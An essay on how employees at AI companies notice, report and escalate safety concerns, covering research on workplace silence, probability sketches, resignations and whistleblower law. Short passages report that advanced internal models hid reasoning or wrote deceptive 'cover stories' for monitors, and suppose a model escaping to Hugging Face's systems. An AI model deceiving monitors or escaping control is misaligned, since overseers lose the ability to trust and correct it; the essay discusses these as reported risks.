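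People who build and test a product know things about it that never get into a report. Someone who tests an AI companion knows what it says when a user tries to hang up. The engineer who built its memory knows which tests the team ran only once and which results changed when someone repeated them.

They know much less about everything else. The tester has spoken mostly to heavy users and hardly at all to the other 381 volunteers. She hasn't seen the tests another team ran on the underlying model last year, and may not know whether any law covers what worries her. Four heavy users told her they had cancelled plans with friends, but she can't tell whether four is a lot, because nobody asked how often they cancelled plans before the trial.

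*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that software engineers usually have no special training in ethics, and argues that they should focus on ethical questions within their own domain, where they can influence the design. This is sensible advice about what engineers should decide, but they should also report hazards outside their domain, because some hazards, such as loneliness, are in no engineer's domain and nobody would otherwise mention them.

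Engineers can also overlook hazards in their own work. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that the developers often didn't realize how many ethical decisions they made. Whoever set the companion to remember conversations for months may have thought of that as just a storage setting.

Even direct observation has become less reliable with the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A tester who reads the reasoning such a model presents may be falsely reassured.

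### One person's doubt is a reason to look

Insiders at these companies also disagree. According to Mills, some think researchers can learn to control the most advanced models, while others aren't convinced and want companies to stop training new ones. They can't all be right, even though they are as close to the technology as anyone.

A company also has a mathematical reason not to let one employee's judgement settle a release. If any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide for everyone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse (2016). Suppose 20 people test a safe product, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a company that cancelled a product whenever a single tester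 objected would cancel most of its safe products.

An employee who raises a concern only has to persuade someone else to spend a day or two checking, not settle whether the product is safe. One person's doubt is enough for that, as it is for a short hold. AI companies already accept a low standard of proof for more serious reports. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the companies that responded said their policies protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain. It would be strange to demand more of a tester who only wants a colleague to look at some usage figures.

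Checks still take time, and a safety team that gets too many requests will do them badly. The tester can help by first asking someone who sees different data, such as the engineer who keeps the usage logs. She has less to worry about if heavy use peaked in the third week and has fallen since, and stronger evidence for her concern if it is still rising.

### Why people keep quiet

Many employees who notice a problem never mention it to anyone who could fix it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they considered important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. All 40 were part-time business students at one university, so the percentages may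 not hold for workers in general, but their reasons for silence are informative:

| What they feared | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Making no difference | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

More people mentioned being labelled than being punished, so a company that only bans retaliation leaves the most common of these fears in place. A label can harm an employee even if no manager decides to punish her. Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get help and does her job less well, which seems to confirm the label.

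In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led units had more errors on record, not fewer as she had expected. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes. A manager who rewards the team that raises the fewest concerns could therefore be rewarding the team that hides them.

In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson examined psychological safety, a shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks in the team, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Teams with more of it asked for help and discussed errors more often, and performed better. The study can't rule out that success made people feel safe.

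A kind manager may still hear nothing. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 employees of a high-technology company, and about half of them felt it was not safe to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they describe five beliefs that people take for granted at work:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
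- She shouldn't go over her boss's head.
- She shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt her career.

In the surveys, these beliefs helped predict silence even after controlling for other known causes. People can bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so a new manager may have a silent team without having caused the silence. The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up is especially dangerous before a release, but a manager can counter it by telling the team that a hunch before launch is more useful than proof afterwards.

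People who feel they have little power are also more likely to withhold concerns. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found this in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. The effect was much weaker when people considered their supervisor open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. So a supervisor can get junior staff to say more even if the company gives them no new authority.

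### Software and AI workers

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns over software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Software engineers are well paid and in demand, but some were less free to object because they needed the salary or would have faced immigration problems if they lost the job. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are.

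Widder and colleagues found that the more of a company's plans a concern calls into question, the harder it is to resolve. One engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in serious accidents, so everyone was nervous, and the company investigated and found a data-entry mistake. A developer of virtual reality software suggested making it usable with one hand and was told that "nobody asked for it". Someone at a payday lender objected to the loans themselves but saw no point in telling the founders, who would have had to close the business to resolve the concern.

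The companion's tester can use this finding when she decides what to ask for. She could ask the company to shorten the companion's memory, which would change one feature, or not to sell artificial friends at all, which would mean dropping the product. If a shorter memory would resolve her worry, she should ask for that. If she believes the whole product is harmful, she shouldn't pretend otherwise, but she should expect a longer argument with more senior people.

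Even people whose job is to raise ethical concerns find it risky. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that might delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a major change was hardest to make. One former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

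Constant reorganization made things worse, because ethics workers relied on personal relationships to get anything done. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Dave, quit a job partly because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, with nothing to protect him. Ali and colleagues also heard that women and people of color who raised concerns often faced more pressure than their colleagues. Many people the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases.

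Newer surveys have similar findings but are less rigorous. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company. But the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, and the 82% figure doesn't distinguish someone who kept quiet once from someone who does so every week.

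Researchers in Oslo had 421 software developers surveyed in 2024. Over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most admitted they would ignore an ethical dilemma at work, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at six leading AI developers. It includes questions about what stops them from speaking up.

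### Five engineers and one hazard

None of these surveys measures how often an employee who notices a particular hazard tells someone about it, although that rate strongly affects whether the company finds out.

Suppose five engineers work on the companion and each has a 40% chance of noticing a hazard. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Now suppose only half of those who notice say so. Each engineer then has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of noticing the hazard and reporting it, and the chance that the company hears from at least one of them is

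1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%.

If only a tenth of those who notice the hazard speak up, each engineer's chance of raising it falls to 4%, and the chance that at least one of them does falls to 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%. The person deciding on the launch therefore usually doesn't know about the hazard, even though someone in the company nearly always does.

Better training in spotting hazards would not help this company much. Even if all five engineers noticed every hazard, the company would hear about only 41% of them if a tenth of the engineers who noticed spoke up. It would hear about more by persuading half of those who notice to speak up, even if the rate of noticing stayed at 40%.

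The calculation assumes that the engineers notice and speak independently of one another, which colleagues rarely do. If all five rely on the same usage report, they may all miss the same hazard. In the extreme case, where either all of them notice it or none does, the chance that the company hears about it falls from 67% to 39%, even though half of those who notice still speak. A company can avoid this by having people look at different evidence, with one tester listening to calls while another reads the logs.

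Colleagues also wait for each other to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, where they heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. At that lower rate, the chance that at least one of five witnesses would go for help is about the same as the chance that a lone witness would.

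Milliken and colleagues found something similar in offices, although an emergency among strangers is different from a product review. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 said their coworkers also knew about it and felt uncomfortable raising it. Each of them might reasonably have assumed that management already knew.

Adding people to a team can therefore make it less likely that anyone speaks up. If the team had ten engineers instead of five, and half of those who noticed a hazard still spoke up, the company would hear about 89% of hazards. But if being in a larger team led engineers to leave it to the others, so that only a fifth of those who noticed spoke up, the company would hear about 57%, less than with five engineers. This is another reason to require each tester to record "proceed" or "hold", and to collect the answers before the group meets.

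### Writing the concern down

The companion's tester has decided to speak. Her first draft might read:

> I'm getting more and more uncomfortable with how attached some users are. I think we may be building something addictive. Could we discuss the ethics of this at some point?

The product manager can agree with every word and do nothing. The draft doesn't describe what happened to anyone, and "at some point" could be after the launch. "Addictive" also invites an argument about definitions. This version, addressed to the head of safety with a copy to the product manager, is harder to put aside:

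> **Decision needed by noon on Thursday: heavy users of the companion**
>
> The companion may be leading some people to withdraw from their friends. By the end of the trial, 19 of 400 users were talking to it for more than four hours a day, up from two in the first week. I've spoken to 11 of the 19, and four have cancelled plans with friends to stay home and talk to it. My notes are attached. I don't know that the companion is the cause, since lonely people may just use it more. If the heavy users saw their friends as rarely before the trial, I'd be much less worried. Please have someone who didn't build the memory feature call the other eight heavy users and 20 light users this week. I'd also like us to start the four-week trial with a shorter memory today, which would delay the launch by one week. Waiting two weeks to start would delay it by three. Please tell me by noon on Thursday who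 will decide and what they've decided. If I don't hear by then, I'll take this to the chief executive.

The note covers the hazard, the evidence, what the tester doesn't know, what she wants done, and a date. If she leaves out her uncertainty, as people tend to do because they think it weakens their case, a manager who discovers it later will trust the rest of the note less. If she says what would change her mind, the investigators will know what to look for.

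People are more likely to take a concern seriously if it includes numbers. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists and found that some AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and quantification. The tester therefore has a good reason to put "19 of 400" near the top. But if she left out the cancelled plans because she couldn't express them as a percentage, the head of safety would learn only that some customers were enthusiastic.

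Demands for numbers can also be impossible to meet. An intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues worked at a company that depended on user engagement. His team could justify slowing the product down only by showing that the company would lose more money otherwise, and he never saw anyone do this. A tester who gets such a demand should ask what evidence would be enough to justify a short check, since that is all she has asked for.

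Some of the ethics workers avoided the word "ethics". One offered to help teams "make a better product" and found that everyone could support that. This approach works well when a model makes more mistakes for some groups of users than for others, but badly for the companion if the company measures quality in minutes of conversation.

### Choosing a channel and going higher

Employees often don't know where to take a concern. Staff at a safety-critical industrial organization, interviewed for *When technology is not enough* (2025), mostly knew how to report a suspicious email, but were unsure how to report other security problems or which ones were worth reporting. AI companies have the same difficulty. In *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to publish whistleblowing policies, one insider admits to not knowing the company's procedures well and says it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them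 directly". A company can spare people that discomfort by giving all new employees a short guide like this one:

| The concern | Who should hear it first |
|---|---|
| A bug or a failed test | The engineer responsible for that part of the product |
| Harm from a product that works as planned | The safety team, with a copy to the product manager |
| A possible breach of the law | Product counsel, who represents the company and not the employee |
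| A manager who ignores or rewrites concerns | That manager's boss, the compliance department or an anonymous line |
| Serious harm that could happen within days | Anyone who can stop the release, by phone, with a written note to follow |

It is usually best to raise a concern first with the person who can fix the problem most quickly. A product manager who first hears of it from the chief executive will feel ambushed, and may put more effort into defending the launch than into checking the usage figures. But an employee shouldn't need her manager's agreement to take the concern further, since the manager may have a deadline to meet.

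If the manager answers in conversation, the tester should write the answer down and send it back the same day: "You decided to launch on the original date and look at heavy use again after a month. Is that right?" This catches misunderstandings, and some managers reconsider when they see their decision in writing. The tester should keep the record in the company's systems, because taking confidential files home can cause her legal trouble.

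If the deadline passes without an answer, she escalates as her note said she would. She can forward the same note, adding who received it and when. Because she announced this in advance, it looks less like a personal attack. If the answer is a reasoned "no", she has to decide whether the reasons address the hazard. She might accept the decision and ask for monitoring after launch if the head of safety called the other eight heavy users and found that they had seen little of their friends for years. If the reply was only that the date couldn't move, she has good reason to go higher.

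Some employees eventually conclude that nobody inside the company will act. AIWI looked at six cases of publicly named whistleblowers and found that all six had tried internal channels first. It also found that the company changed something in every case. This is weak evidence that going outside works, because people whose complaints led to nothing are less likely to become known. Before going outside, employees need to find out which disclosures the law protects.

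### What the receiver owes the employee

A person who receives a concern should tell the employee the name of the decision-maker, the deadline, the grounds for the decision, and where she can go if she disagrees. This addresses the fear that speaking up will make no difference, which a quarter of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees mentioned. It also influences colleagues, since many employees decide whether to speak up based on what happened to the last person who did.

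Managers' first reaction can also affect whether an employee speaks up again. One man in the 2003 interviews had suggested new ideas in a meeting. Senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy and later sent unkind emails, and he became cautious about speaking up. The head of safety may privately think the tester is wrong about the companion, but can still thank her, ask what she saw and tell her who will look into it.

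The decision-maker should be one named person, because a concern sent to "the safety team" can wait for months while each member assumes someone else is handling it. Like whoever lifts a hold, that person shouldn't benefit from an early launch. The deadline for an answer should depend on the launch date, so a concern about next week's release needs an answer within a day or two, while one about next year's design can wait a month. The reasons given have to address the hazard itself, so "We discussed this and feel comfortable" is not an adequate reply to the tester's concern about heavy users.

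Answering concerns properly takes less work than managers may fear. If each person at a 200-person company raised two concerns a year, about eight would arrive each week. If each took half a day to check and answer, one person would spend about four days a week on them. Some would take far longer, but many would be duplicates or things a colleague could explain in five minutes.

OpenAI employees can raise concerns with managers, human resources, compliance, the legal department or an anonymous line that the company opened in April 2024, according to a January post on its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). The policy forbids retaliation. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations and may share some with the board's audit committee. But the companion's tester needs a team that specializes in judging whether a product harms its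 users, and none of these teams does.

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* only 25% for its speak-up culture, because it refers to the policy on raising concerns but doesn't itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The policy provides much of what the framework leaves out, but written guarantees may not persuade employees who expect less obvious retaliation. Another insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

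Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a safety decision on technical grounds can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel of three reviews it, ideally subject experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends this process as a model for a government-run project to build very advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it a resolution mechanism because it is meant to settle the dispute, whereas a reporting mechanism mainly makes sure that leaders know someone disagrees.

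An employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent her before the panel. This is better than an ordinary anonymous tip because the panel can question the surrogate. It protects her less on a small team, where everyone knows who listened to the companion's calls. Fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using such channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated even though most formally forbid it.

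A full panel would be too slow for a launch three weeks away, but the companion company could use two reviewers from outside the product team. They would read the tester's note and the head of safety's reply, speak to the tester and the head of safety, and give the chief executive a written opinion within five working days. The tester could choose one of the reviewers. If the reviewers disagreed, the chief executive would receive both opinions in full.

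## When employees act together, refuse work or resign

Suppose both reviewers recommend the trial with a shorter memory, and the chief executive reads their opinions and decides to launch the companion on the original date anyway. The tester has nobody left to turn to inside the company. But the six engineers who maintain the companion's memory all agree with her, and the company can't easily launch without them.

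### Where employees' power comes from

Employees have power over a launch when replacing them would be slow and expensive. If one of the six engineers refuses to work on the memory, the other five can cover for her, and the launch slips by perhaps a week. If all six refuse, the company has to hire and train replacements, which might take four months. If four weeks of delay cost $2 million, one engineer's refusal costs $500,000, and a refusal by all six costs about $8.5 million.

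In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, as Goldman (2024) recalls in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire the employees and OpenAI was worth little without them.

A company also needs a good reputation to recruit researchers and win customers, and employees can damage that reputation. The post announcing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 115 million views within about a day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). AFP (2026) reported that fears about AI had intensified in the weeks when employees of major companies were resigning with warnings about it.

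Employees also gain power from knowing what their colleagues think. Suppose 60 employees would sign a petition, but only if at least 40 others did. If the list is public from the start, it stays empty because nobody wants to sign first. If the organizers keep the names secret until 41 people have signed, all 60 can sign without the risk of being named in a smaller group.

Layoffs weaken all of these checks, because people who fear losing their jobs are less willing to annoy a manager and face more competition for the next job. Foreign employees may also risk their right to stay in the country. A worker in the US on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

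Shares that an employee doesn't yet own are another reason to stay quiet. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, but still held shares in OpenAI, a former employer. Few junior employees have other shares to rely on. OpenAI's exit papers could once put at risk the equity of people who criticized the company after leaving, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Vox's 2024 reporting. After a public backlash, Altman promised to revise the papers.

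AI may weaken employees' power more than any of these does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI agents can do the work of five of the companion's six memory engineers, a refusal by those five would not delay the launch much. The sixth, who supervises the agents, might be harder to replace than before, but would have to refuse alone. Employees who want lasting safety commitments therefore have a reason to ask for them soon.

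### What each kind of pressure costs

| Action | What it may cost the employee | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Little, though managers may remember who signed | One decision, especially if leaders already have doubts |
| Open letter | Future employers can read it, and the current one may resent the publicity | Public debate and law, or a decision that embarrasses the company |
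| Refusal to work on a product | An assignment, a bonus or the job | A launch date or a design, if few other people can do the work |
| Union action | Months of organizing, and lost pay in a strike | Pay and working conditions, possibly including a right to refuse certain work |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and access to the product | Public attention and recruitment, but little inside the company afterwards |

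A petition is the easiest of these actions to take and to ignore, so its effect depends on whether leaders expect more disruptive action to follow. Refusing work has an advantage over resigning because the engineer stays close to the product and can return to work once the company meets the condition. The six engineers could offer to do everything except prepare the long memory for launch. The company might respond by moving them to other work, but it would still lose time.

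A union can keep up pressure after a dispute has died down, but it has limited say over products. US law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, but generally not over what they sell. A union at the companion company could therefore more easily win a rule protecting the bonuses of employees who decline to work on a product than a rule requiring the product to have a shorter memory.

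### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The same program led to a dispute at Clarifai, a much smaller AI company, with the opposite result. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) describes how Liz O'Sullivan wrote to the chief executive on behalf of a group of employees, asking whether the company's technology would end up in weapons and seeking a commitment to several ethical measures. The chief executive later told a meeting that Clarifai would probably supply technology for autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan quit the next day.

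Thousands of Google employees objected to the Maven contract, which the company's cloud chief had told staff was worth only $9 million. Google could satisfy them at little cost, so Maven is weaker evidence of what employees can do when they object to a flagship product.

After Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The withdrawal also didn't keep Google out of military work. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It had also become easier for Google to defy its employees. After staff held sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired dozens of people and said they had disrupted its offices.

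The 2018 campaign ended one contract and also led to a weapons pledge that lasted more than six years. But Google's leaders had written the pledge and could remove it without asking the people who had campaigned for it.

### How OpenAI's president came to back down

The 2026 dispute over Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was about political donations. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It backs pro-AI candidates for Congress and campaigns against some who want stricter regulation. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

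Brockman said the donation was personal, but employees criticized it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, first reported that on June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post the company was about to publish. The post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that the couple had no plans to donate more "at this time".

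So Brockman cancelled his second $25 million donation. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000, less than a hundredth of that amount, for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

Staff pressure probably wasn't the only cause. The second payment was due in the first quarter of 2026 and hadn't arrived by June. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, stresses the public backlash against AI, which made any link to the group embarrassing. The Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in claiming a victory, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. But Brockman addressed his message to employees and named their distraction as a concern, so it is reasonable to think they made a difference.

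The super PAC had little need for the money. It had taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its network still had $34 million in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The concession also didn't help Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The two largest AI super PAC networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, and he lost the primary in June.

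### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 statement was about the speed of the whole industry. Its signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they don't ask anyone to slow down now. They want governments to have that option later if needed.

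The list grew from 1,134 names at publication to 1,171. It includes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

Because so many leaders signed, a junior researcher at Anthropic risked little by signing too. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of employees' willingness to defy their employers than signatures on a petition against a launch would be. The statement also imposes no duty on the companies, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that companies should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

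Addressing the government still makes sense. The statement describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If OpenAI's staff persuaded it to wait six months, rivals could use the time to catch up, and the industry might be no safer. Employees of several companies can reduce this problem by making the same demand of all their employers, but they can't bind a company whose staff didn't sign.

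Yildirim reports that by September OpenAI was backing two bills that would require independent audits of AI companies, and that its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. These steps fit the spirit of the statement. But the attack on Hugging Face, which became public in the same month as the statement, also gave the companies a strong reason to act.

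### Winning once and winning every time

An employee campaign can stop a contract or a donation by winning a single decision. To change a company's course, employees have to influence decisions that leaders make again with every product. Suppose staff have an 80% chance of winning each time the company considers weakening a safety rule. The chance that the rule survives five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of winning each time may also fall as the original campaigners leave and newspapers lose interest.

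The six engineers could therefore ask for more than a four-week delay. They might ask the company to require the safety team's signature before launching any product with long-term memory, and to promise not to change that rule without the board's approval and 60 days' notice to staff. The company could still abandon the rule, but employees would have two months to object. A public promise would be even harder to abandon quietly, because customers and regulators could also notice.

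This kind of demand is harder to win, because a chief executive who would gladly delay one product may refuse to accept limits on the company that last for years. If the engineers can get only the trial, they should take it, since it may protect the companion's first users.

### The argument over leaving

Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". Coxon objected mostly to the race rather than to a particular decision. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic had not, from what Coxon had seen, compromised safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that a company under pressure to race would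 eventually have to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed, believing that the company was trying its best. He and Coxon disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces the risk.

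David Robinson, who had written OpenAI's launch safety reports, left after three and a half years with a more specific objection. Robinson described the company's method as trial and error, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and notes that the technology news site TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

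Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged others to follow. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Safety researchers may therefore be helping to speed up what they fear. Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also has a stake in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and, by his own account, lacks people.

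The main argument against resigning is that the people most likely to object leave first. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about quality leave an organization, it loses the people who would have complained the loudest. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future AI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

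Even a few resignations can greatly reduce the chance that someone objects to a hazard. Suppose a team of 20 includes four people who would object to any hazard they noticed, and each has a 40% chance of noticing one. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If three of the four resign, it falls to 40%. If the company replaces the three, and each newcomer has a one-in-five chance of being someone who would object, the chance of an objection rises only to about 53%.

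This calculation holds only if the company sometimes acts on objections. If it overrides every one, the four who stay achieve nothing and may make the company look more careful than it is. Hirschman also noticed that people can always find a reason to stay, because the worse an organization becomes, the more it seems to need them. An employee who would never leave gives her managers less reason to take her objections seriously.

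Employees should therefore decide whether to stay based on what they have been able to change. A researcher who can place a hold, or whose objection delayed a launch last year, does more good by staying than someone whose warnings have changed nothing in three years. The companion's tester could write down now what would make her resign: "If the company launches without the trial, and after three months heavy use is still above one user in twenty and nobody has acted, I'll resign." She will find it harder to keep changing these conditions if she shows the note to a friend outside the company.

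If several employees decide to resign, they will have more effect by giving notice together before the launch than by leaving one at a time after it, because the company will face a launch delay that it can still avoid by negotiating.

### Whom do the employees speak for?

Collective pressure from employees doesn't always make an AI company safer. AI researchers are unelected, they earn far more than most of the people their products affect, and many own shares in the company. When OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return, they overruled a board whose formal duty was to the company's charitable mission, and many of them expected to profit from a planned share sale. The board had explained itself badly, and the employees may have been right, but they weakened the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

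Employees also campaign for causes that have little to do with safety. Maldonado describes Amazon staff pressing for renewable energy and a Google engineer joining a demonstration for Facebook's cafeteria workers. Google ended forced arbitration in sexual misconduct cases after employees walked out. These may be good causes, but an executive who has fought several such campaigns may dismiss a safety petition as just another one.

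Executives have no more of a public mandate than employees do. Coxon's objection that a gamble with everyone's future "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" applies at least as much to the leaders who take the gamble as to the employees who protest. An engineer who refuses to build something claims authority only over her own work, but she claims much more if she tries to decide permanently what adults may buy.

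Employees have a stronger case when they ask for time, evidence or an outside decision. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, asks an elected government to act. The companion's six engineers would have a stronger case for a four-week trial and a review by people outside the company than for insisting that nobody should ever sell an artificial friend. If they also want the company to buy renewable energy, they should ask for that in a separate letter, so that the chief executive can't use a disagreement about energy to reject the trial.

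## Protecting employees who object or report outside the company

Suppose the company launches the companion without the longer trial, and a safety researcher who studied the 19 heavy users wants to tell California's attorney general about them. Most American employers may dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so before she writes, she needs to know whether a law forbids retaliation for this report.

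### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to correct the problem. They don't have to be right about the violation, but they do need to have one in mind. The law may therefore not protect a researcher who reports that some adults may come to depend on a product's friendly voice, because no law clearly forbids selling them such a product.

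The same gap in protection applies to much larger dangers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under test might break out and reach Hugging Face's systems, and who warned the government. They conclude it is unclear whether the law would have protected this employee, who could not have pointed to a violation.

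Lawmakers had a reason to tie protection to illegality. A judge can check a report against a statute, whereas an employee could describe almost any disagreement about strategy as a danger. But a federal law for government employees has for decades protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't taken these words to require a catastrophe. New York applies a similar test to private companies. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, New York's law also protects contractors and covers serious harm to even one person.

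### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 closes part of the gap. Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report it to a manager, the attorney general, a federal authority or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

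A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee may not find out which reading is correct until she is in court.

Besides reaching SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage, the catastrophe must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is. If an AI companion contributed to hundreds of suicides, those wouldn't count either, because each would be a separate incident.

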